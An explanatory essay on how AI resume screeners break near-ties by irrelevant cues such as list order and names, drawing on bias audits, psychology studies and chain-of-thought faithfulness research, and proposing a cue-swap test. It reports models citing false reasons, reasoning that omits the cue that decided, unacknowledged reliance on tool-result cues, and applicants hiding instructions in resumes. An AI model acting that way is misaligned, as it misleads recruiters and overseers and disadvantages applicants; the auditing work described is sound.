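Many models also failed to notice small differences. When the resumes differed by a single qualification, GPT-4o-mini picked the better applicant only 50% to 59% of the time, depending on which model had generated the resumes. In one pair, one resume added only a line about technical curiosity and keeping up with new technology, and six of the nine models abstained. If an employer used one of those six to check another model's choices, that model might accept the slightly worse applicant as readily as the better one. Checking answers can therefore miss the bias when applicants are nearly equal, as well as when they are exactly tied. The researchers suspect that such small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs.

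#### Who won the ties

Discriminant validity measures how often a model picks someone, but not whom it picks. The study's appendix gives the outcomes when an equally qualified man and woman competed and the model could abstain. Four of them show how little the two things have to do with each other:

| Model and job | Picked the man | Picked the woman | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, software engineer | 0% | 4% | 96% |
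| GPT-5, wind turbine technician | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, nurse practitioner | 17% | 31% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini, wind turbine technician | 33% | 49% | 18% |

Claude picked someone in only 4% of the pairs, which may be just a few, but when it did, it almost always picked the woman. GPT-5 wrongly picked someone in a third of the pairs for technicians but didn't favour either sex.

Across all the models, explicit signals mattered more than names. When an award or membership revealed the group, models picked White men over an equally qualified rival in 14% of pairs, White women in 22%, Black men in 24% and Black women in 25%. When only a name indicated the group, the four rates were between 10% and 12%.

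When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often overall, although GPT-5 was close to even. For a sales job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed. The researchers suggest that training meant to remove bias against women and Black applicants has overcorrected. Their race results for competing software engineers when the models could abstain are unreliable, because the table repeats the gender figures exactly.

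The researchers also read some of the models' justifications. In a few, the model correctly described the applicants as equally qualified, then chose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. A recruiter who compared the two resumes could catch that false claim. But the choice itself would still be acceptable, and she wouldn't know whether order, a name or a turn of phrase had decided it.

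#### Abstaining too often

A model that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of equal pairs, but also on 26% of pairs in which one applicant was better. With resumes adapted from real ones on Reddit instead of generated ones, it abstained on 57% of the unequal pairs.

The difference between the two abstention rates is more informative because it measures how well a model distinguishes ties from clear cases. In the software jobs, the difference was 94 percentage points for GPT-5, 70 for Llama 3.3 70B and 6 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the adapted resumes, it fell to 41 for Llama 3.3 70B, so that model's high score on equal pairs reflects a general reluctance to choose as well as an ability to spot ties.

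If a person reviews the undecided cases, a model that abstains too often is usually safer than one that abstains too rarely. But it also sends more of the close choices to that person, who may have biases of their own.

#### Differences in wording

The equal pairs differ in more than the demographic signal, because the researchers also reworded them. A model may have picked one applicant because of the phrasing. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested the effect of phrasing by rewriting resumes for 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations without changing the competence they showed. Even the models that ranked candidates best reversed a large fraction of their decisions.

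If a model chooses Schultz from an equal pair, we can't conclude that his name or sex decided it. Averages over many pairs are more reliable, as long as neither group consistently gets the better-phrased version.

Researchers can avoid the problem by not changing the wording. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants whose profiles are identical except for the name. But exact copies can exaggerate position bias, as the identical portfolios did.

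### Differences that appear in a realistic prompt

Most screening tools assess one application at a time and give a yes or no answer, rather than comparing two people. Applicants therefore can't tie with each other, but one can be close to the line between an interview and a rejection, where either answer is defensible and a small influence can decide the outcome.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real resumes from information technology workers and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With a simple prompt, interview rates for the groups were almost equal, as earlier studies had found.

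They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no".

Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The language about diversity on Meta's careers page does not seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same size after the researchers removed it.

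In one test, Karvonen and Marks found 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning about these resumes never mentioned race or gender. Each answer was an ordinary acceptance or rejection with a plausible explanation, so a reader could detect the bias only by comparing the answers to both versions of a resume.

#### Did the details create the bias?

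The added details may have made the models weigh race and gender more heavily. But a bias of the same size could also produce a larger gap if the details brought more applicants close to the cutoff, where bias changes more decisions. An instruction to accept only the top 10% changes who is borderline. Interview rates alone can't separate these explanations, so the models may already have had the bias under the simple prompt.

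Better evidence suggests that the models were responding to race and gender themselves, not to something else about the chosen names. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios to find directions in the open-weight models' internal activity that distinguish the groups. As a model read each resume, they moved its activity to the midpoint along those directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test. This also worked on resumes without names, where the only clue was membership in an alumni network at a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black men.

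### Names and order in the audits of late 2026

Three audits from September and November 2026 compared the effect of an applicant's identity with the effect of order. They found little or no consistent penalty for minority applicants. Order mattered in all three, but the size of its effect varied widely.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and used names that signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the rankings, applicants listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that order mattered more.

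The models could declare ties, and they did so for every set of applications that were identical except for race or a detail such as a hobby. They never declared a tie when the applications differed in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran did not test a forced ranking of identical applications, reasoning that position would be the only systematic influence on it. Their audit therefore shows little bias in models that may declare a tie, but it doesn't show how the same models would behave in a system that makes them choose.

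*Can AI Judge You?* compared surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames and found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting. Individual scores still sometimes differed widely. For one weakened resume, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, while other resumes showed gaps in the opposite direction. The researchers searched for these examples after the main test, so they may be noise. But the average difference could also be near zero if a name helped some applicants and hurt others.

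Order had a much stronger effect in the same study. Nemotron 3 Ultra chose the stronger of two resumes 58% more often when it came second, and less than half the time when it came first. Because one resume was better, this preference for the second resume is an override, and an ordinary accuracy test can detect it. If the resumes had been equally good, the same preference would have produced no errors.

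#### How a fixed order can reverse the conclusion

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scenarios about two people with identical qualifications. In the hiring scenarios, one candidate was White and the other was from a marginalised group, and the prompt ended by telling the model to select one. In the main test, the prompt always listed the White candidate first.

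When Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked someone, it picked the White candidate about 84% of the time, so it seemed to favour White candidates strongly. When the researchers reversed the order, the White candidate's share fell to about 5%.

They separated the two influences in the same way as the portfolio experiment separated position from content. On their scale, +1 means that every pick went to the White candidate and −1 that none did. The two results are +0.68 and −0.91:

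- Half their sum is −0.11, a slight lean towards the marginalised candidate.
- Half their difference is +0.80, a very strong lean towards whoever comes first.

In hiring, all six models leaned towards the first candidate (by 0.42 to 0.80) and towards the marginalised candidate (by 0.11 to 0.58). An auditor who had used only the original order would have got the direction of Claude's demographic bias wrong, even with thousands of answers, because the cue and the group always went together.

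Many of these picks occurred because the prompt told the model to select one candidate. In the scenarios that had this instruction, removing it raised the share of cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated the two candidates equally from 22% to 94%. The share rose from 53% to 100% for GPT-5.5 and from 4% to 76% for GPT-OSS 120B, which still picked someone in about a quarter of cases when it didn't have to.

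### When a patterned tie-break does harm

When a cue decides only ties, it is hard to say who loses from a single decision. The employer gets an equally good applicant, and the one who was turned down had no stronger claim to the interview. I think the only objection is that it is uncomfortable to choose someone for a silly reason.

The losing applicant has a stronger complaint over many decisions. She can't claim that she deserved to win, but she can reasonably claim the same chance as her rival. A tie-break takes that chance away if the cue follows her from one decision to the next. If the software shuffles the list every time, even a model that always picks the first of the tied applicants gives them equal chances. If the list is alphabetical, the same people keep losing. Suppose one of them ties for ten different jobs. She would lose all ten about once in a thousand times if fair coin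 flips broke the ties, but every time if a fixed cue worked against her.

This matters more when many employers use the same system. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million real applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than expected by chance. Black applicants sent about 26% of their applications to positions where the screening disadvantaged Black applicants by US standards.

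The study doesn't show how many of these rejections were close calls, and some people may have been weak candidates everywhere they applied. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, by the same researchers, adds that much about the technology's effects remains unclear as vendors build new tools on language models. But the data do show that the same people can be rejected repeatedly when one vendor screens for many employers.

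Whether a shared tie-break leaves someone without a job depends on where in the ranking it falls. In the model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate, and those that use the algorithm all get the same ranking. Suppose ten firms that all use the algorithm hire one person each. Two candidates tied for third place will both be hired whichever is ranked first, but if two are tied for tenth, the one placed eleventh gets no job, because no firm has a different ranking that might have put her higher.

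A consistent pattern isn't always a fault. Bhargava and colleagues point out that some theories of justice favour the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal. An employer who adopts such a policy openly can defend it, but couldn't defend a model's accidental preference for the candidate listed first.

Applicants can also exploit a cue once they discover it. If the software lists applications by time of arrival and the model favours the first, applicants gain an advantage by applying early. If certain phrases win close choices, applicants can copy them. Some also hide instructions to the model in their resumes. In *Can AI Judge You?*, such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards, and less than 6% of the time when the prompt clearly separated resume text from the employer's rules.

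A recruiter who reads the resumes can fairly easily catch a hidden instruction that gets an unqualified person shortlisted, because the qualifications will be missing. A planted cue that only breaks ties is much harder to catch, since everyone who benefits from it is qualified.

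## Why the stated reasons do not mention the cue

If reading the answers doesn't reveal the bias, the recruiter could ask the model to explain them. It would again cite Behrens's senior title and leadership or, if Schultz had come first, his engineering degree and planning experience. Either explanation would be true and relevant to the job.

When the recruiter asks "Why Behrens?", she may want a justification, that is, what counts in Behrens's favour. Or she may want to know why the model picked Behrens rather than Schultz. Philosophers call an answer to the second question a contrastive explanation, because it has to include something that made the difference between the two.

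Suppose the senior title adds 1 to Behrens's score, the engineering degree adds 1 to Schultz's, and being listed first adds 0.5. Behrens wins when she is listed first and loses when she is listed second. Her title is the same both times, so it can't explain the different results. It does explain why she would beat an applicant with neither qualification, since she would lead by at least 0.5 in either order. "Because of her title" is therefore a good answer if the recruiter is asking why Behrens was chosen over that weaker applicant, but not if the recruiter is asking why she was chosen over Schultz.

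When two tied options have different strengths, each usually has something true in its favor, so the model can give a sound justification for whichever one the cue makes salient.

### When people break ties with a relevant reason

Sometimes the stated reason does break the tie. *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974) reports four experiments on how people choose between options they regard as equal. Slovic predicted that people would take the option that was better on the more important dimension, because that choice is easy to justify, whereas most theories of choice implied that they would pick at random.

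In the first experiment, 41 students compared two baseball players, one with a better batting average and the other with more home runs. One of the four numbers was missing, and the students filled it in so that the players would be equally valuable. Three weeks later they ranked four players, including those two, and again a week after that. If they had picked at random, about 10 students would have preferred the player with the better average both times, and about 10 the player with more home runs. The actual numbers were 22 and 6. When they compared two teams, one stronger against the league's best team and the other against its worst, the split was 26 to 5.

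The second experiment used ten pairs, including college applicants, car tyres and routes to work. About 100 students made the options in each pair equal, chose between them, and later rated which dimension mattered more. In 78% of choices, they picked the option that was better on the dimension they rated more important. The figure ranged from 64% for athletes compared on chin-ups and sit-ups to 88% for gift packages of cash and coupons. When they chose again a week later, 80% gave the same answer.

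Filling in a missing number may be a poor way to find out what someone values equally. In the third experiment, Slovic therefore trained 14 smokers to draw curves through all the combinations of cigarettes and money that they valued equally, and based part of their pay on the results. He left out five smokers whose curves depended too much on the starting point. Of the other nine, five consistently chose more money, one consistently chose more cigarettes, and one favoured a particular combination and otherwise took the money. The last two showed no pattern, and one of them said he was choosing at random.

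In the fourth experiment, eleven staff members at a research institute imagined hiring one of two typists. Typist A was faster, typist B produced better-looking work, and the participants were told that these advantages exactly cancelled out. Ten of the eleven chose B.

Slovic then interviewed six more employees about the same choice. Five picked B, and one refused to choose and suggested flipping a coin. In the interview Slovic presents as typical, the employee first doubted that B was so slow. When the interviewer insisted that the differences counted, the employee credited B with more intelligence. The interviewer replied that the job was only typing, and the employee credited B with more imagination. The interviewer then said the typists were equal even with that advantage counted, but the employee still chose B, because other people would see the quality of the work and not the effort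 behind it. The employee rejected a coin flip, saying, "It just wouldn't be my way of solving a problem."

Someone who can't accept that two options are tied isn't breaking a tie, so the fourth experiment may show people turning the tie into a clear choice. The first three experiments have a similar weakness, because people may give the main dimension more weight when they choose than when they adjust numbers. If so, the options weren't equal by the standards people used to choose. Slovic himself suggests that the need to justify a decision matters only when people choose.

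The quality of a typist's work is relevant to the job, so it isn't a cue. Someone who says "I chose B for the quality" may be correctly explaining why they chose B over the alternative, because quality favours B wherever B appears in the list. A lopsided record on tied pairs therefore doesn't prove that a cue was responsible. A model that always broke ties by seniority would also have a lopsided record, and its stated reason would be accurate.

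### The identical stockings

The best-known evidence that people give the wrong reasons for their choices is a supposed consumer survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In it, 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so quality could not be the reason for any choice. From left to right, they received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to figures that *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) takes from a follow-up paper by Nisbett and Wilson.

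When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When they asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

The percentages correspond to about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had made no difference, we would expect about 13 for each pair, and 11 people changing their choice would be enough to produce the actual split. Many of those who denied the effect may therefore have been right that they would have picked the same pair anyway. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have been correct in saying that something else mattered more to them, and that some may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

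Another of their experiments is closer to the choice between Behrens and Schultz. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", that were meant to make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the share of students who gave the intended answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

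Those reasons may all have been true, and about half of the students who gave an intended answer would probably have given it without the word pair. But Tide was just as well known to the students who hadn't memorised the words, so its fame can explain why it is a likely answer but not why students who had memorised them gave it twice as often.

People also blamed noise that had no detectable effect on their judgments. Of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, 55% said the noise had lowered their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson's results fit the idea that people report what they would expect to influence a judgment. Noise is a plausible distraction, while the position of a stocking seems to have nothing to do with its quality.

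#### True and false reasons

The philosopher Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, separates several things that could be going on when someone explains a choice of this kind. Suppose three people all say that they chose the rightmost stockings because they were the brightest:

- Sylvia really did see them as brighter, perhaps because of where they were, and chose them for that reason. Her explanation is correct, although her belief about the stockings is false.
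- Roberto chose them because of their position, and brightness played no part. He doesn't know this and sincerely gives the wrong explanation, which philosophers and psychologists call confabulation.
- Swati also chose because of position, but she took the question as a request for a justification. She wasn't trying to say what had caused her choice.

All three say something false, because the stockings were identical. Bortolotti's fourth character, Freya, chooses between two different nightgowns. She takes the softer one because it is on the right, but says that she chose it because it is softer.

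Bortolotti also gives a hiring example in which a director says that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience than Arya, though the two were equal on both. Anyone who reread the CVs could discover the mistake about experience, just as a recruiter could discover that the "better formatting" a model cites isn't there. The model's explanation for choosing Behrens is like Freya's. Checking it against the resumes would only confirm that Behrens has the more senior title.

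Tests with identical options can make bad explanations seem easier to catch than they are. If a model chooses between two copies of one resume, any advantage it states must be false, but if two applicants are equally good in different ways, it can cite a real strength of the one it chose.

#### Do the results hold up?

Later studies agree that position affects choices between identical things, but disagree on which position people prefer. Nakajima and colleagues report that one group found the preference for the right only when people were in a hurry, and that a replication by Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, had mixed results. In an American study, a supermarket stocked the same product in four rows, and 71% of the items shoppers took came from the middle two.

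Nakajima and colleagues tried to repeat that study in Japanese supermarkets and found a small preference for the right. In displays with four rows, shoppers took items 127, 143, 165 and 181 times, from the leftmost row to the rightmost. The preference was stronger in a university cafeteria, where diners took an estimated 66 pairs of chopsticks from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right.

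One explanation is that most people reach with their right hand. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, supposedly to monitor them, and had them pick items from the shelves of a mock shop. Those who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those who used their left took 63% from the leftmost. The participants thought the study was about their physical state.

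These studies make it unwise to predict that people will favour the item on the right. They provide little evidence about whether people know what influenced them, because the supermarket and cafeteria studies only counted what people took.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) instead questions what the stocking experiment shows about self-knowledge. It argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might report accurately that she compared the fabrics and settled on the fourth pair, without knowing what made that pair seem best. On this view, the experiment doesn't show that her introspection failed, because introspection was never supposed to reveal such causes.

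This may be a fair defence of the shopper, but it doesn't help a recruiter who is trying to find a bias, because she needs to know the cause. A model could report every step of its comparison correctly and still leave out why the comparison favoured Behrens.

### How vague standards make room for a cue

People sometimes want a factor to count even though they know it shouldn't. *Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) proposes that such a factor has more influence when the legitimate considerations are ambiguous, and supports this with two studies in different settings. "Elastic" refers to the room for interpretation that the ambiguity leaves.

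Suppose a recruiter is choosing between Schultz, who has an engineering degree, and Behrens, who has a senior title. She thinks the degree is worth 4 points for the job and the title between 2 and 6. If she wants to hire Behrens, she can value the title at 5, and if she wants to hire Schultz, she can value it at 3, since she honestly considers both values possible. If she knew the title was worth exactly 3, she could not justify choosing Behrens.

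An experiment by Snyder and colleagues (1979) shows the same thing with films. People had to decide whether to watch a film with someone who had a disability. They were more likely to avoid that person when they could pass it off as a preference for a different film. The difference between the films gave them a respectable reason, and an observer could not tell from a single choice whether it was the real one.

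People seem to stretch the facts only within limits. *Stretching the Truth* reports four experiments on how people communicate uncertain information. Their reports were not purely opportunistic, but vaguer information gave them more room to report a value that suited them.

Hsee suggests that people are justifying the decision to themselves. But an improper factor whose influence stays constant could have a similar effect, because someone who is unsure how much a qualification is worth may give it less weight. That would narrow the gap between the options, so the improper factor could decide more choices.

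Elastic justification is also an imperfect model of position bias, because nobody is tempted to favour the first name on a list. But the hiring standards leave the same room for interpretation whether the influence is a wish or list position. If the employer hasn't said how a senior title compares with an engineering degree, a model that gives the title more weight whenever Behrens comes first doesn't break any stated rule.

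A person's sense of what matters can also change to fit the choice. In one set of experiments, people made the same decision twice, six to eight weeks apart. Each time, the importance they gave to each attribute shifted to support the option they were about to choose. Between the two decisions, it returned nearly to its original level. Someone making such a decision who says "leadership matters most to me" may be sincere, but the statement is partly a result of the decision.

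### Does having to give reasons help?

Research suggests that people who have to defend their choices may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Asking a model to defend its choices could therefore backfire for an employer who wants it to ignore irrelevant details.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied how adding a third product affects the choice between two others. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and C is worse than B in every way but not clearly worse than A. Adding C makes people more likely to choose B, although C gives no information about whether B is better than A. Simonson proposes that people can use B's superiority to C as a new argument for B, and that this argument can break the tie.

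The effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. Someone with different tastes may not accept an argument about how much each feature matters, but nobody can deny that B is better than C. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, likewise found that having to answer to others did not reduce the effect and might increase it. Prompting people to think about whether they might regret the decision eliminated the effect in two experiments, with 62 and 242 people.

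In hiring, an applicant who resembles Behrens but has a lower title and fewer skills could serve as C. A recruiter who has to write a report could then say that Behrens was the stronger of the two senior engineers. That would be true, but it would not be a reason to prefer her to Schultz.

### What models say about cues

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader might expect this reasoning to mention a cue that affects the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint in the prompt and, when the answer changes, checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

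Turpin and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was option A. This made models more likely to answer "A" to the next question, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. On questions about people, models also chose answers that matched stereotypes and gave other reasons for them.

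Those models had not learned to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that had. It used six kinds of hint and measured how often, when a model relied on a hint, the model's reasoning mentioned doing so. The rate was often below 20%.

#### How a cue can stay out of the reasoning

If the model names Behrens first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have caused the choice. The model is continuing a text that already contains the answer, and the likely continuation is what people usually write about successful applicants. People rarely write that they chose an applicant because she was at the top of the list.

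If the model writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning can affect the verdict and still leave out the cue. Suppose listing Behrens first makes the model slightly more likely to begin with her strengths. After writing two sentences about her leadership, the model will usually pick her whatever the list order. Deleting those sentences might change the answer, so they are part of the cause, but the cue helped determine which sentences the model wrote.

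*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* describes a similar process in people. Someone favours a conclusion because of a factor that does little to justify it, such as self-interest, and then looks for a proper justification. That factor biases the search, and the justification they find doesn't mention it.

#### Where the cue appears, and in what form

Most tests of this kind put the hint in the user's message. But models that act as agents also read emails, documents and search results retrieved through software tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning mentions cues from those sources as often as cues in the user's message.

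They gave 15 models with public weights 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each scenario came with evidence about which side the user would favour, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers varied two things about that evidence:

- **Form:** a plain summary of the user's preference, or raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.
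- **Location:** the user's message, or the result of a tool call that the researchers had written into the conversation. The text of the cue was the same in both places.

The study's cases are closer to ties than those in most tests with hints, because it counts a case only if the model didn't commit to a side when there was no cue. Its standard is also stricter than a mention of the cue, since the reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference.

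In all 15 models, this decision appeared in the reasoning more often when the cue was a summary than when it was raw material, and more often when the cue was in the user's message than in a tool result. The difference between the two locations ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1 32B.

These percentages only cover answers that matched the cue, so they don't show how often a model follows a cue without saying so. For that, the researchers use

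unacknowledged share = share of answers that match the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of a model's answers match the cue and the reasoning acknowledges it in 40% of those, the unacknowledged share is 30%. OLMo rarely acknowledged cues in tool results, but it rarely followed them either, so its unacknowledged share was low. The two GPT-OSS models often followed cues and rarely acknowledged them. In every model, the unacknowledged share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

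Trouble understanding the raw material does not seem to fully explain the summaries' advantage. The 11 models the researchers checked could all tell which side the user favoured more than 80% of the time. When the researchers adjusted for how clear the models found each cue, the summaries still had an advantage of 13 to 14 points.

#### Could the silence be accurate?

An answer can match a cue by coincidence. There were only two sides, so a model that ignored the cue and always took a side at random would match it half the time. It would be correct for its reasoning not to mention the cue. Across all the models, 43% to 58% of answers matched, depending on the form and location of the cue.

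Coincidences could even produce differences like those that Gema and colleagues found. Suppose a model always takes a side and always acknowledges a cue that influences it:

| | Cue in the user's message | Cue in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the cue decides | 20% | 10% |
| Other answers that happen to match | 40% | 45% |
| All matching answers | 60% | 55% |
| Share of matching answers that acknowledge the cue | 33% | 18% |

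The model never hides an influence, but it pays less attention to tool results, so the share of its matches that it doesn't acknowledge rises from 40% to 45% for them. The real models' unacknowledged answers are probably a mixture of coincidences and influences that the reasoning left out. Comparing the answers to opposite cues in the same scenario would help to separate the two.

The 63 resumes from Karvonen and Marks's hiring test are better evidence on this point, because the decision changed with the demographic signal and the reasoning never mentioned that signal.

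Models may mention the order of two resumes even less often than they mention a user's preference, but Gema and colleagues didn't test this. A preference may be a legitimate thing to take into account, and a model that mentions it may simply be describing good service. The model can also refer to the words in the prompt that state the preference, while the prompt doesn't normally discuss the order of the resumes.

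#### Asking for more disclosure

Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the difference narrowed mostly because the unacknowledged share rose for user messages. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

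More reasoning lowered the unacknowledged share in some models. GPT-OSS-120B's share fell by 5 to 12 points when it went from medium to high effort. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its two settings.

Even reasoning that doesn't state the decision might contain other signs of it. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rate how tailored each answer seemed to the user. When it could read the reasoning, it would rate an answer that followed a cue above one that didn't 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the reasoning, this rate fell by only 1 to 2 points for cues in the user's message and by no measurable amount for cues in tool results. An older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning for cues in either location.

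The exact rates depend on the grader. The main results use Claude Haiku 4.5's grades. When GPT-5.6 Luna graded the same reasoning, it found more acknowledgements for every model, but the overall pattern was the same.

### Does a justified choice need any further explanation?

One could object that the recruiter already has everything she is entitled to. Behrens is a defensible choice, and the reason the model gave for choosing her is true. If the applicants are tied, there is no reason to prefer Behrens to Schultz, so it is unfair to fault the model for not giving one.

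For a single decision, I think this is mostly right. But a choice made without a reason still has a cause, and an accurate report would be "they were equally good, and I took the first". The recruiter needs to know the cause to predict what the model will do next, or to make sure the same applicants don't keep losing. The stated reason, "Behrens has the more senior title", would lead her to expect senior titles to win close choices, and she would be wrong about half the time if the order varied at random.

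The objection also does not account for the word "because." "Behrens has a senior title" describes only Behrens, but "I chose Behrens over Schultz because of her title" implies that her title outweighed his engineering degree in the model's decision. That can be false even if every statement about the applicants is true.

A recruiter can check the claim by asking whether the model would have weighed the same reason in the same way if the cue had been on the other option. With Schultz listed first, there are four main possibilities:

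| The model now picks | It cites | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Behrens | Her senior title | Order didn't decide the choice, and the title may have |
| Behrens | A different strength | The choice is stable, but the explanation isn't |
| Schultz | His engineering degree | The weights changed with the order |
| Schultz | His place in the list | The explanation names the cue |

The economist Christine Exley applied much the same test to people's attitudes to risk. As Ridout (2020) describes the experiment, participants chose between certain and random payments to themselves, between certain and random donations to charity, and between payments and donations. They counted risk against the donation when the donation was riskier but in favour of their own payment when the payment was riskier, a pattern that no stable attitude to risk can explain.

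A participant who kept the money and said "the donation was too risky" would have given a reasonable explanation. Only the choices in which keeping the money was the risky option show that risk wasn't the deciding factor.

Failing this test doesn't mean the stated reason was irrelevant. In the example with scores of 1 and 1, Behrens would lose to Schultz in both orders without her senior title. The title made their scores equal, and being listed first then put her ahead. Passing the test doesn't rule out other cues either. If Behrens wins in both orders, her name may still have decided the choice.

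When two options are incomparable, one recruiter can reasonably give more weight to leadership and another to engineering. But if the same model gives more weight to leadership whenever Behrens is listed first and to engineering whenever Schultz is, its stated weights don't explain its choices.

The recruiter has to reverse the order and run the prompt again to find out whether the order mattered. Asking the model only produces another stated reason. Nearly all the people who chose between identical stockings denied that position had mattered.

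## Tests that reveal what decided a tie

Suppose the recruiter reverses the order of the two resumes, runs the prompt again, and gets Schultz instead of Behrens. The order may have decided the choice. But if the two scores were nearly equal and the software samples its answers, the model might have changed its answer anyway. One pair can't show which happened, so she needs to test many pairs and change one thing at a time.

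Say she suspects that the model favours applicants whose names are in bold type. She can show it the same pair twice, with the bold type first on one name and then on the other. This is a cue-swap test. The full version has seven steps:

1. Build 200 pairs of resumes with the same qualifications in different words. If the model prefers one applicant, it can't be because that applicant is better qualified.
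2. Add pairs in which one applicant is slightly, moderately or much better. These rule out the possibility that the model ignores the resumes altogether, and they show how large an advantage the bold type can override.
3. Put one name in bold, then put the other name in bold in a fresh prompt. The resumes stay the same, so a preference for something in one of them can't explain a change in the answer.
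4. Run each pair with neither name in bold. Otherwise she wouldn't notice if bold type helped Schultz whichever name it was on.
5. Show every version in both orders. If the bold name always came first, she could mistake an effect of position for an effect of bold type.
6. Repeat each prompt several times. If identical prompts get different answers, chance explains some of the other changes too.
7. Run the whole set twice, once as a forced choice and once with "equal" as an allowed answer. The model may pick the bold name only because it has to pick someone.

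Testing a pair five times in every combination of three versions of the bold type, two orders and two sets of allowed answers takes 60 runs, so the 200 equal pairs take 12,000.

### Counting the answers

Take the simplest part of the test, in which the model must choose and sees each of the 200 equal pairs twice, with the bold type on a different name each time. Suppose the results are:

- In 60 pairs, the model picks whichever applicant is in bold.
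- In 20 pairs, it picks whichever applicant is not in bold.
- In 120 pairs, it picks the same applicant both times.

The answer changed in 80 pairs, but it would be wrong to conclude that bold type decided 40% of the choices. Some of those answers would have changed without it. A chance change is as likely to go against the bold type as with it, so the recruiter should subtract one group from the other:

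net effect = (60 − 20) / 200 = 20 percentage points

The bold applicant won 60% of all the comparisons and the other applicant won 40%, which gives the same difference.

Random switching cancels out on average. If the model independently picks whichever applicant is in bold with probability p each time, it picks the bold applicant in both versions of a pair with probability p², and the other applicant in both with probability (1 − p)². The difference is 2p − 1, which is the bold applicant's chance of being picked minus the other applicant's. A model that flips a coin has a p of 0.5, so it changes its answer in half the pairs on average, but the expected net effect is zero.

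McNemar's test checks whether a net effect is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the pairs that didn't change:

McNemar's statistic = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

If bold type had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reach 20 in roughly one in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect is still fairly wide, at about 12 to 28 points.

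Very different models can have the same net effect:

| What the model does | Follows the bold type | Goes against it | No change | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin every time | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 points |
| Picks the bold name 60% of the time in every pair | 72 | 32 | 96 | 20 points |
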